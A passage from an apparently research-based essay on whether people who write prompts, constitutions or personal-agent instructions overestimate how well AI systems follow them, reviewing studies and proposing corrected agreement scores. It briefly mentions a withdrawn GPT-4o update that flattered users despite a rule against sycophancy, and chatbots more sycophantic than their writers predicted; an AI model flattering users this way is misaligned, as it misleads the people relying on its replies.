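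Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the 60 rule sets in the pool guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both when the rules guaranteed a win and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who approves a prompt after one good reply makes a similar mistake, because the reply shows only that the instructions permit success, not that they prevent failure.

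Translating the rules into English did not reliably change participants' accuracy, although they preferred the English versions. Writing a specification in plain language may therefore not make it easy to check. Part of the difficulty seems to be imagining all the situations that a rule allows, which is hard in any notation.

The researchers also asked how confident people were in each answer. Those familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to help identify errors. The experiment measured participants' confidence in their judgments about rules, which isn't the same as perceived alignment, and none of them had written the rules.

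### What prompts leave out

Most prompts are far from complete. Developers often write a few instructions, look at some replies, and add another instruction when something goes wrong. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to the requirements developers never add.

The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the requirements, then checked the replies against all 20, mostly using another language model. In 41 per cent of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 71 per cent, and only 23 per cent for requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather.

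Casual testing is also least likely to cover those circumstances. Someone who tests a travel assistant only on domestic trips won't discover that it fails to mention visas. A writer's own tests therefore often miss the same requirements that models tend to miss.

Models also met 65 per cent of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts when the researchers left those requirements out. A prompt writer who asks for a summary at the top, and gets one, may credit the instruction for something the model would have done anyway. That mistake doesn't harm the summary, but it could give the writer too much faith in the rest of the prompt.

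Models didn't reliably meet every requirement even when the prompt stated them all. When prompts contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3, a smaller model, and 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o, or about three missed requirements per reply. Some requirements conflicted, but others failed for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81 percentage points. A writer who tests only the newest instruction may not notice that adding it has made the model stop following an older one.

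These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow long lists of instructions better. Following long lists better would not have fixed the meeting assistant, because it had only two instructions and the man had not said which took priority. A more capable model might match the priority he intended more often, but he would then need more tests to find the remaining failures.

A specifier's accurate impression can also become outdated when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to get much worse after an update. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to meet a requirement that its replies be easy to skim. Someone who correctly judged in May that a prompt worked could therefore have been wrong by August, even if the prompt hadn't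 changed.

The assistant may not point out that something is missing either. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a test in which AI agents fixed more software problems when they could get missing information through follow-up exchanges, but had trouble detecting that their instructions were ambiguous. So the man shouldn't assume his instructions were complete just because the assistant didn't ask about his manager.

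People also don't always know what to change after seeing a failure. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti and Wu, 2025) studied beginning programmers who wrote prompts for code. The information in a prompt predicted whether it would succeed, but students got stuck making trivial edits. The man could similarly spend an evening choosing between "decline" and "always politely decline" without mentioning his daughter. This skill may take time to learn. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, 2026) found that a 45-minute lesson probably improved how well people specified their goals, but only modestly.

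### Standards that change during testing

Testing a specification too little can make people underrate it as well as overrate it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied people who were new to writing prompts. As summarized in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), the participants tended to generalize from single failures and discard prompts that might have been good, even though they had an interface for testing systematically.

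Shankar and colleagues found that people's standards can also change while they test. They observed nine professionals who used language models in their work. The participants developed automatic checks for the outputs of a model that had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. They then graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that agreed best with their grades.

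Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them discover what their criteria were. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not anticipated. One wasn't sure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". This is a sensible way to learn what one wants, and it means that a specification written before grading had gaps its writer could hardly have avoided.

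Others reinterpreted a criterion to fit the model's outputs. Two people first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to accept any output in which most entities were proper nouns. They may have realized that the original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standards because the model kept failing to meet them. If 60 of the 100 outputs met the strict rule and another 25 met only the looser one, the model's score would rise from 60 to 85 without any change in its behaviour.

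Measuring alignment requires a settled account of what the person wants. If someone adopted their standards after reading the outputs, a score based on those standards may partly measure how far the person has adapted to the system. Grades are also an imperfect record of people's opinions. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, although they didn't think it was bad.

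Shankar and colleagues also asked participants whether the automatic checks matched their grades, which is close to asking about perceived alignment. On a seven-point scale, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8, so helping to specify the checks hadn't made everyone enthusiastic about them. Participants gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria. They had also seen a report of how often the checks differed from their grades, which people who write their own prompts seldom see.

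### Errors that do not depend on taking part

A colleague who had read the man's two instructions and watched his three tests would have had as much reason for optimism as he did. If both overestimated the assistant by the same amount, there would be no participation effect. Overfitting can make a specifier badly overconfident even when pride, effort and a sense of ownership play no part.

The experiments on rules and ready-made rewards support this explanation, because people made many errors about specifications they had not written. Booth and colleagues studied only people who had written their own, so we can't tell from their results whether outsiders would have missed the same faults. Researchers could test this by asking each expert, and someone else who had watched the same training runs, how many of the 12 layouts the expert's reward function would work in. Each layout has a definite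 answer, so they could check both predictions.

Writing a specification might make its faults harder to see. The man knows that the 5 p.m. limit has no exceptions, so he may read that into his instructions, while his colleague might ask what happens if the manager wants to meet at six. But only he knows about the nursery, so he would recognize the wrong answer immediately, and his colleague might think it was right. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

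Writers also normally choose their own tests. A colleague free to try any invitation might have tried the manager at 6 p.m. and become less confident than the man. The two would then differ because they had seen different evidence, even if writing the prompt had no effect on how the man judged what he saw. A yoked experiment that showed both people the same tests would remove this difference. It could therefore find no participation effect even if writers were more overconfident than other people in everyday use.

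## Constitutions written with or by the people they are meant to reflect

Unlike people who write prompts, who can try them immediately, members of the public who help write a constitution usually give their suggestions to a developer, who selects and rewords them before training a model that the contributors may never use. Testing whether contributing makes people overrate such a model would require asking contributors what they think of it and comparing their answers with its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have each consulted about a thousand people, but neither reports asking them to judge the resulting model. A much smaller project at a food charity came closer to such a test.

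### From public statements to a trained model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

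Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as keeping the AI up to date with the news.

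An algorithm divided participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers chose statements by their support in both groups rather than by total votes. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.77. If 98 and 65 per cent agree, it is 0.64. If the first group is twice as large as the second, nearly nine in ten people overall support each statement, but the lower-scoring one has much less support in the smaller group. The researchers set the threshold at 0.723, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

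They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two texts shared about half of their ideas. The public's version had more about impartiality and about accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

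| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics problems | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating from head-to-head comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating from head-to-head comparisons | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
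| Similarity to Americans' answers in political surveys | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

The two ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The 22-point lead was barely statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant.

These comparisons show that the public's constitution did not make the model less capable and that it probably reduced bias. They do not show whether the contributors got what they asked for, because Huang and colleagues recruited the raters separately, through a company that supplies paid workers. The researchers define success as behaviour consistent with "a public's preferences for its behavior" and acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure it.

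The political survey results show why it would have been useful to ask the contributors what they thought of the model. The model trained on their principles more often declined to give political opinions, probably because they had asked for impartiality. As a result, its answers matched those of Americans less closely, whatever their political leaning. That would be a fault if the model were meant to stand in for the public, but it may be what the contributors wanted from an assistant.

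Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, and the other refused to answer. The first model also tended to agree with principles from its own constitution when the researchers quoted them. Such agreement is weaker evidence than the moon answer, because a model can endorse a principle and then fail to apply it.

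Contributors saw no examples of model behaviour while voting, and the researchers left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Two people could therefore have voted for the same principle while expecting different answers from a model that followed it. If both had then tested the model, one might have been disappointed with its answers.

### OpenAI's consultation on its model rules

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a consultation that started with people's rankings of replies and worked back to principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked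 the same replies according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI concluded that the public largely agrees with the Model Spec.

The figure supports a narrower claim that people largely agreed with GPT-5 Thinking when it had the Model Spec to apply. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. A model that has learned what people like could rank replies much as they do without any rules. If GPT-5 Thinking had reached 78 per cent agreement without seeing the Model Spec, the document would explain little of that agreement. The figure is also weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, because OpenAI produced three of every four replies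 specifically to represent different opinions.

OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the rejected proposals included custom political content and erotica, which OpenAI considered too risky. OpenAI points out that participants had judged each reply on its own, so someone who approved of an erotic story, for example, had not had to weigh it against children's safety. That is a fair reason for caution, but the company still made the final decision on some of the subjects where it and the public disagreed most.

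Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI writes that to know whether it had understood the participants, it would have to ask people about each change and about "its downstream effects on model behavior". Participants had judged replies that OpenAI prepared before it changed the rules, not replies from a model trained on the new rules.

### Approving a text

Asking people whether they approve of a finished constitution is easier than asking them to test a model. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they approved of two constitutions, each with ten principles. A language model had inferred the first from people's choices between pairs of replies. For the second, called the grounded constitution, the researchers also used the reasons people gave for their choices and what PRISM participants had written about the principles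 AI should follow.

Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the grounded one for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both texts. On a five-point scale for personal use, they rated the grounded constitution's principles at 4.44 and the other's at 4.57, which was not a significant difference. Factual accuracy was the most common reason for preferring the grounded constitution, but the principle about it ranked tenth out of 20 when people rated principles separately.

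Bell and colleagues conclude that the combination of principles matters. People who read a whole constitution can notice what it leaves out, which they can't do when rating one principle at a time. One participant complained that the losing text covered style but not ethical reporting. The separate ratings were also so high that they left little room for differences to appear. Still, the result points to a risk in projects like the one on Polis, where people vote on single statements. Every principle in the final text could be popular even if most contributors would find the whole inadequate.

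The survey respondents had not helped write either constitution, so participation cannot explain their preference. The people whose words the researchers had used did not see the resulting constitution. Bell and colleagues therefore describe it as a candidate, and say that developers should ask the people concerned to ratify it before training a model on it. Ratification would show whether the researchers had misunderstood people's values, but not whether training would work, because voters would have only the text to judge.

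Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The model trained on the constitution people preferred was safer, at least on these prompts. It made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of its replies, compared with 37 per cent for the other model. But nobody could have predicted the 11 per cent by reading the principles, and the researchers chose not to show survey participants the replies because many of the prompts were highly offensive.

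In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between text and behaviour. They first asked a language model to choose between replies according to various principles, and compared its choices with people's. Wording a principle positively ("most reliable" rather than "least unreliable") raised the odds of a match by 27 per cent. They then trained a small Llama model on 58 principles from Anthropic's published constitution. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama judged whether the trained model's replies fitted that principle better than the original model's did.

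| Principle | How often the trained model's reply fitted better |
|---|---|
| Avoiding aggression | 63% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62% |
| Respect for human rights | 34% |
| Putting humanity first | 25% |
| Average of all 58 | 46% |

A figure of 50 per cent would mean training had made no difference. By this measure, the model followed its constitution slightly less well after training than before. It tended to do better on principles about avoiding something specific and worse on broad, positive ones, though there were exceptions. But its scores for resisting misuse and attempts to get around its safeguards rose. A developer who ran only those safety tests would have thought the constitution was working well.

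The model was small and is now old, its training method was simple, and the judge was no more capable than the model it judged. Larger models may follow broad principles much better. But more than half of the public's principles in Anthropic's project were positive. If people prefer the kind of principle that is hardest to train into a model, they could most strongly approve of the texts that the model is least likely to follow.

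### Being heard

People may think well of a constitution simply because someone asked for their opinion. Organizational psychologists call this the voice effect. Work by Korsgaard and colleagues (1995) and van den Bos and colleagues (1996) supports the idea that people consider a decision fairer when they have had a say in it. It also suggests that they may trust the decision less if the people in charge ignored the views they gave.

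Believing that a decision was fair is different from believing that it matched one's wishes. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) separated the two in a randomized experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of predicted support for a policy alongside other people's experiences of the issue saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted them more, even though the decisions suited them no better. Similarly, a contributor could trust a public constitution without thinking that the model shares their views.

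It is also unclear whether the effect applies to software as it does to managers. In Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detector experiment, people who gave corrections lost trust in the detector, and the loss did not appear to depend on whether the detector improved.

### Contributors who checked their models

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues studied people who did get to compare a system with their own judgment on new cases. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity whose volunteers drive surplus food to organizations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

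Fifteen people completed every stage. Each built two models of their opinions. A computer learned the first from their choices between pairs of possible recipients, and they specified the second by assigning points for things like travel time, poverty and the time since the last donation. They then chose between recipients in 50 new pairs. A researcher showed them how often each model had matched their choices and went through every case where a model had failed to match or the two models had differed.

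For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models agreed with their owners 83 per cent of the time on average, and the models made from explicit rules 78 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The learned models varied widely, with one scoring 94 per cent and another 56. Ten of the 15 people said the learned model represented them better.

One man chose the rules he had written, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90 per cent. He had seen both scores, so he need not have been overrating his rules. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he trusted his rules more than the case-by-case answers used to score them. If he was right about what he wanted, the learned model was reproducing his mistakes. Measured alignment depends on which of a person's judgments the researcher treats as the standard.

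The final algorithm combined 23 personal models by a vote. Each model ranked the possible recipients, with more points for higher ranks, and the algorithm recommended the recipients with the most points. Participants had agreed that the charity's staff should have the most votes, 46 per cent on average. The test on 50 new pairs covered only the personal models. Someone whose own model matched their choices 90 per cent of the time could still often disagree with the combined algorithm.

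All the participants said that involving different groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. The study had no comparison group that received the same algorithm without helping to build it, so it can't show how much of this came from taking part. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A volunteer agreed that it was fair but trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food. She might never have noticed this disagreement without taking part.

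### Participation without power

Critics of participatory design worry about "participation washing", in which participation makes an institution look accountable without changing what the institution does. Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn that participation can serve as a superficial stamp of approval, and Donia and Shaw (2021) argue that co-design can give a system legitimacy while leaving the main choices unchanged.

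The organizers of the Anthropic and OpenAI projects made important choices themselves. Huang and colleagues decided how to score statements, how many ideas to include and how to train the model, and they say their process did not cover organizational or governance decisions. OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept. Neither company asked the participants whether it should build or release the models.

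The criticism raises a problem that studies of contributors could miss. When a company announces that a thousand people helped shape its model, it may also impress customers who had no part in it. The publicity could then mislead contributors and customers equally, even if taking part had no effect of its own.

In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton review 95 participatory AI projects and call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". They distinguish trust, which people have, from trustworthiness, which a system has if it deserves their trust. Participation may increase either one without the other.

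Legitimacy is one good reason to involve people, even if doing so makes some of them too confident that the AI is aligned. Many political philosophers hold that people who must live under a rule should have a say in it, even if their involvement doesn't improve it. People who disagree about values may also be able to accept the result of a fair process. On this view, a constitution can succeed without matching any one contributor's wishes, just as a law can be legitimate even though some people voted against it.

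Participants also have information that developers lack. Staff at the food charity had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but some volunteers' models gave as much weight to the recipients' needs. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organizations. Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On a scale where 0 means every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 means one receives them all, the algorithm scored 42, compared with 68 for the charity's human dispatchers. It also sent more food to poorer areas, without making deliveries less efficient.

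Leaving people out can also cause problems. Boston officials wanted to use an algorithm to set school start times and reduce racial disparities, but the plan did not account for constraints that mattered to the community. The city abandoned it after residents objected. Consulting residents might have revealed those constraints earlier, even without giving them formal power.

The benefits at the food charity came from a project that gave participants unusual influence, since their own models cast the votes. A consultation in which a developer can discard any suggestion may still collect useful information, but it has a weaker claim to legitimacy, and its contributors have less reason to think the resulting model reflects them.

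### A constitution that people keep revising

Most public projects collect contributions only once. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a continuing process for publicly backed national models, with Denmark as their example. People would draft a constitution, then repeatedly test, criticize and revise it. Citizens could propose provisions or challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide how to respond.

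The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. If a disagreement persisted after informed discussion and reflected a real difference in values between groups, the constitution would include the minority's wording beside the majority's. This might help prevent overconfidence, because a contributor who sees their preferred wording recorded as a minority view has less reason to assume that the model will act on it.

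Beltoft and colleagues admit that citizens' suggestions carry little power by themselves. They place these suggestions in the middle of Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, where those in charge inform and consult people but need not act on what they hear. The committee would hold the real authority. Beltoft and colleagues also concede that participation washing is hard to prevent through design.

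A simulation tested the process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. The constitution stayed at least 90 per cent free of harmful provisions in nearly every run until more than 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert them. Giving developers three-quarters of the committee seats made the process almost immune to such attacks. But the simulation assumed every developer had good intentions, so it favoured the arrangement that gave the public least power.

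Even when all the simulated citizens were honest, only 77 per cent of harmless proposals got into the constitution, because the committee could not keep up with submissions. Real contributors whose ideas waited for months might feel ignored. If the voice effect applies, a slow process could lower their trust even though nobody had rejected their ideas.

Beltoft and colleagues call the share of provisions that are not harmful "effective alignment". This measure describes only the document, so a perfect score would not show that any model followed it. They did not train a model and leave tests with repeated training to future work. Those tests will matter most for this proposal, because contributors can correct a provision that works badly only if they see what a model does with it.

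### Developers' judgements of their own constitutions

Developers also help specify AI systems. They often spend years on a constitution, and their reputations depend partly on how well it works, so they might be even more likely than the public to overrate the result. But they also see far more evidence of failure than outside contributors do.

AI companies are often cautious in public about how closely their models follow these documents. Anthropic has warned about the gap between intention and reality, and OpenAI has stated in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that early tests across a broad range of scenarios showed progress over time as well as areas for improvement. Such statements suggest that the companies don't believe their models simply behave as specified, but companies also have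 legal and commercial reasons not to promise too much.

Developers' actions can reveal more about how they expect a model to behave. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI later withdrew the update and presumably would not have released it if it had expected to do so, so its staff seem to have overestimated how well the model would follow that rule.

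This is evidence of a calibration gap, but not of a participation effect, because the users who tried the update early had not written the Model Spec and seemed to like the new version too.

Developers can also overstate how well a model or document reflects the public. Huang and colleagues write that their model "seems to reflect some of the preferences and values of everyday Americans". The wording is careful, and the model's lower bias scores give the claim some support, but they had not asked those Americans whether it did. OpenAI's claim that the public largely agrees with the Model Spec has a similar weakness, since participants never read the document and an OpenAI model interpreted it for them.

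A published adherence score would not settle whether developers are overconfident, because it does not show what score they expected.

Researchers comparing a constitution's writers with outsiders would also need both groups to agree on what counts as following it. Writers know what they meant by an ambiguous sentence, and OpenAI's internal reviewers could consult the intended interpretation when they considered changes to the Model Spec, but outsiders have only the text. Suppose a principle says that a model should be "balanced", and its writers meant that it should present every serious position on a question. An outsider might think it means that the model should avoid extreme conclusions. The two could then give the same reply different marks even if neither overrates the model.

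## How to check a specifier's belief against the system's behaviour

When an agent answers on behalf of one person, that person can supply the right answers, which avoids arguments about what a principle means. Researchers can then compare what the person expected the agent to do with what it did. But a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of writing the instructions from the effects of the instructions' quality, the choice of questions and the person's own inconsistency. Separating these takes several kinds of test.

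### Giving the same system to someone else

To control for the quality of the instructions, a study can include a yoked partner who judges the same agent but didn't write its instructions. Asking the writer for a forecast before the writing begins also controls for what they already believed. Experiments on control often lack such partners. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), people played a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked with an AI teammate. Its settings could encourage or discourage putting onions in the pot, plating the soup or delivering it. People found the AI more effective and more enjoyable when they controlled these settings. They may have given it the jobs they disliked, so the result doesn't show whether choosing the settings improves people's opinion of a teammate that suits them equally well.

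Copying each player's settings to a second player wouldn't fully solve this, because a teammate set up to deliver soup is a poor fit for someone who likes delivering it. Pairing people with similar opinions, as Solomon did, would reduce the problem.

### Predicting answers to new cases

Someone who hasn't read the instructions should choose the test questions, ideally at random from the situations the agent will face. The writer of the instructions should give their own answers and predict the agent's before seeing any of its replies, so that the replies can't influence their answers or predictions.

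Predictions for individual questions reveal more than a predicted total. Two people may both correctly expect 70 matches out of 100 when only one of them knows which answers to check. To measure this, researchers can ask for the probability of a match on each question. They then square the difference between that probability and the result, counting a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the agent matches and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70 per cent every time, for an agent that matches on 70 per cent of questions, averages 0.21. A lower average shows that the person knows something about where the agent fails.

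In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid 300 people in the United States to make such predictions. Participants first made nine choices about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user it knew nothing about, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the model's average choice. On average, people gave the stranger 27 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49.

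The researchers' score for the group is 0 if the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 if it equals the model's. It is the prediction's distance from the average human choice divided by the sum of its distances from both choices. Here that is 4.4/(4.4 + 17.3), or 0.20. This was the highest score of the nine choices, and the lowest was 0.08, so people expected the model to behave much more like people than it did.

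Participants also expected the model to choose as they had. For every extra token someone gave away, their prediction of the model's gift rose by about a third of a token. Generous people also predicted more generosity on a question they hadn't answered themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict more accurately. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other humans' choices, those people projected their own choices to a similar degree.

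These errors arose without anyone writing instructions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may make choices more like people's. But if people with different preferences each expect the same model to choose what they would, some of them must be wrong.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested how well people could predict the traits of a chatbot they had written instructions for. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would show eight traits. The researchers compared these predictions with scores based on the model's internal activity. To score empathy, for instance, they recorded how that activity differed when they told the model to be empathetic and when they told it to be detached, then measured how far each participant's instructions pushed the model in the empathetic direction.

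By this standard, participants overestimated empathy, encouragement and honesty, and underestimated sycophancy. Their predictions were still informative, with a correlation of 0.68 between predicted and measured empathy. The size of the errors is less certain because the researchers had to convert people's ratings to the scale of the scores, which they acknowledge may have made the predictions look more extreme. A more serious limitation is that the scores describe a small model's activity before it writes a reply. Counting flattering replies in real conversations would be a better check, and outsiders who had read the same instructions could also make predictions.

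### Telling one's own agent from a stranger's

Even an accurate forecast doesn't show that the agent has captured anything particular to its owner. General answers may feel personal because of the Barnum effect. To test for this, the owner reads two unlabelled sets of answers to new questions, one from their own agent and one from a stranger's, and says which came from their own. If they can't tell, or rate the stranger's agent as equally faithful, their approval of their own agent is poor evidence that it represents them in particular.

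The stranger should be similar to the owner in age, politics and circumstances, or the owner could pick the right agent by its politics alone. The answers shouldn't contain giveaways such as a daughter's name. Each owner also needs to make many choices, because someone who guesses will get at least eight out of ten right about 5 per cent of the time.

*Who are you?* reports a related test with friends and colleagues as judges. Each judge chatted at the same time with one of the researchers and an imitation of that person built from ten years of personal messages. Judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in eight, so the test was too small to show whether the judges could tell the difference.

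*Who are you?* summarizes another test, in which models trained further on a person's messages were better at imitating everyday chat, while models that looked up stored messages were better at reproducing opinions. This suggests a reason to remove differences in style, since an owner who chose by tone could pick the agent that is worse at reproducing their opinions.

Researchers can also swap agents between people without asking for anyone's impression. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average human answer to each question, leaving only each person's differences from that average. In one large dataset, replicas built from people's earlier survey answers accounted for 4.4 per cent of these differences. When the researchers compared each replica with the wrong person, the figure fell to at most 0.04 per cent. The replicas had therefore captured a little of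 what distinguished their owners from other people.

Ye and colleagues tested what replicas gained from seeing their owners' past ratings of other conversation partners, and swapped in someone else's ratings for comparison. When replicas saw their owners' ratings, their average rating of a new partner rose from 4.47 to 5.71 out of 7, close to the human average of 6.0. When they saw someone else's, their ratings had almost no correlation with their owners' (0.005). The researchers think the past ratings mainly taught the replicas how generously their owners rated, and that learning an owner's taste would take more than the one to three past ratings available. An owner who saw the more realistic ratings might wrongly conclude that the replica had learned whom they would like.

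### How much agreement is possible

Complete agreement with a person's answers is the wrong target for an agent, because people answer inconsistently. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same questions from a general social survey twice, two weeks apart. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports 81.7 per cent across 17 other tasks, although its measure gives partial credit for close answers.

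Zero is also the wrong starting point, since even a generic agent gets some matches. A corrected score allows for both problems:

Corrected score = (own agent's agreement − generic agent's agreement) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves on retest − generic agent's agreement)

The generic agent is the same model without any information about the person. In an invented example, a man's agent matches 78 per cent of his answers, the generic agent matches 72 per cent, and he repeats 84 per cent of his answers when asked again. The score is (78 − 72)/(84 − 72), or 0.5, which means his instructions closed half the gap between the generic agent's match rate and his own consistency.

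The raw 78 per cent overstates the effect of the specifier's instructions, which added only 6 points to the generic agent's 72 per cent. He repeats 84 per cent of his own answers when asked again, so the instructions closed half of the 12-point gap, a score of 0.5 (6/12). On questions that divide people more, the generic agent might match his answers 50 per cent of the time and his own agent 67 per cent. The raw figure is lower, but the score is again 0.5 (17/34) if he still repeats 84 per cent of his answers.

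The man could also predict 78 per cent exactly and still overrate his instructions. Researchers can check for this by asking him to predict the generic agent's result too. If he says 50 per cent, he believes his instructions added 28 points.

Applying the formula to Park and colleagues' results shows how misleading raw agreement can be. They did not report how often a generic agent agreed with people on these questions, but we can substitute 59.3 per cent, the share of responses matched by predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone.

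| Information given to the model | Agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts such as age and gender | 60.4% | 0.05 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.02 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.50 |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.50 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.67 |

The self-description is the closest of these to a persona that someone writes for an assistant. It scored 60 per cent, which was hardly better than ignoring the individual. A weak model is an unlikely explanation, since the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better with interviews. However, participants wrote only a brief paragraph and had no chance to test or revise it, whereas the interviews averaged about 6,500 words.

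The choice of baseline affects the result. Ahn and colleagues found that the average human answer was a better prediction than the personalized model's in all four datasets they examined. A personal agent could therefore get a positive score against the same model without a description, but a negative score against the average human answer.

A score can also exceed 1. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time will give the same answer on two occasions 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always gave the usual answer would match them 90 per cent of the time, so its score would be above 1.

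The score is unstable when the person's consistency is barely higher than the generic agent's agreement. If these are 75 and 72 per cent on 100 questions, one extra match raises the score by about 0.33. Even the man's score of 0.5 would be rough. If exactly one of the two agents matches him on 20 of 100 questions, his agent's 6-point lead would typically vary by 4 or 5 points between sets of questions, so the score could easily be near 0.1 or 0.9. Researchers need to either ask each person several hundred questions or average the differences across many people before dividing.

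### Bringing trust into line with performance

If these tests show that someone overrates an agent, the obvious remedy is to warn them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three kinds of warning with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered once, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time, by design. Some participants also saw a reminder to verify the advice. For others, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, or left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

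These changes often made people follow bad advice less, but they tended to make people follow good advice less too. Bo and colleagues therefore divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate for bad advice. If a warning reduces those rates from 60 and 40 per cent to 45 and 30 per cent, the ratio stays at 1.5, so people have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

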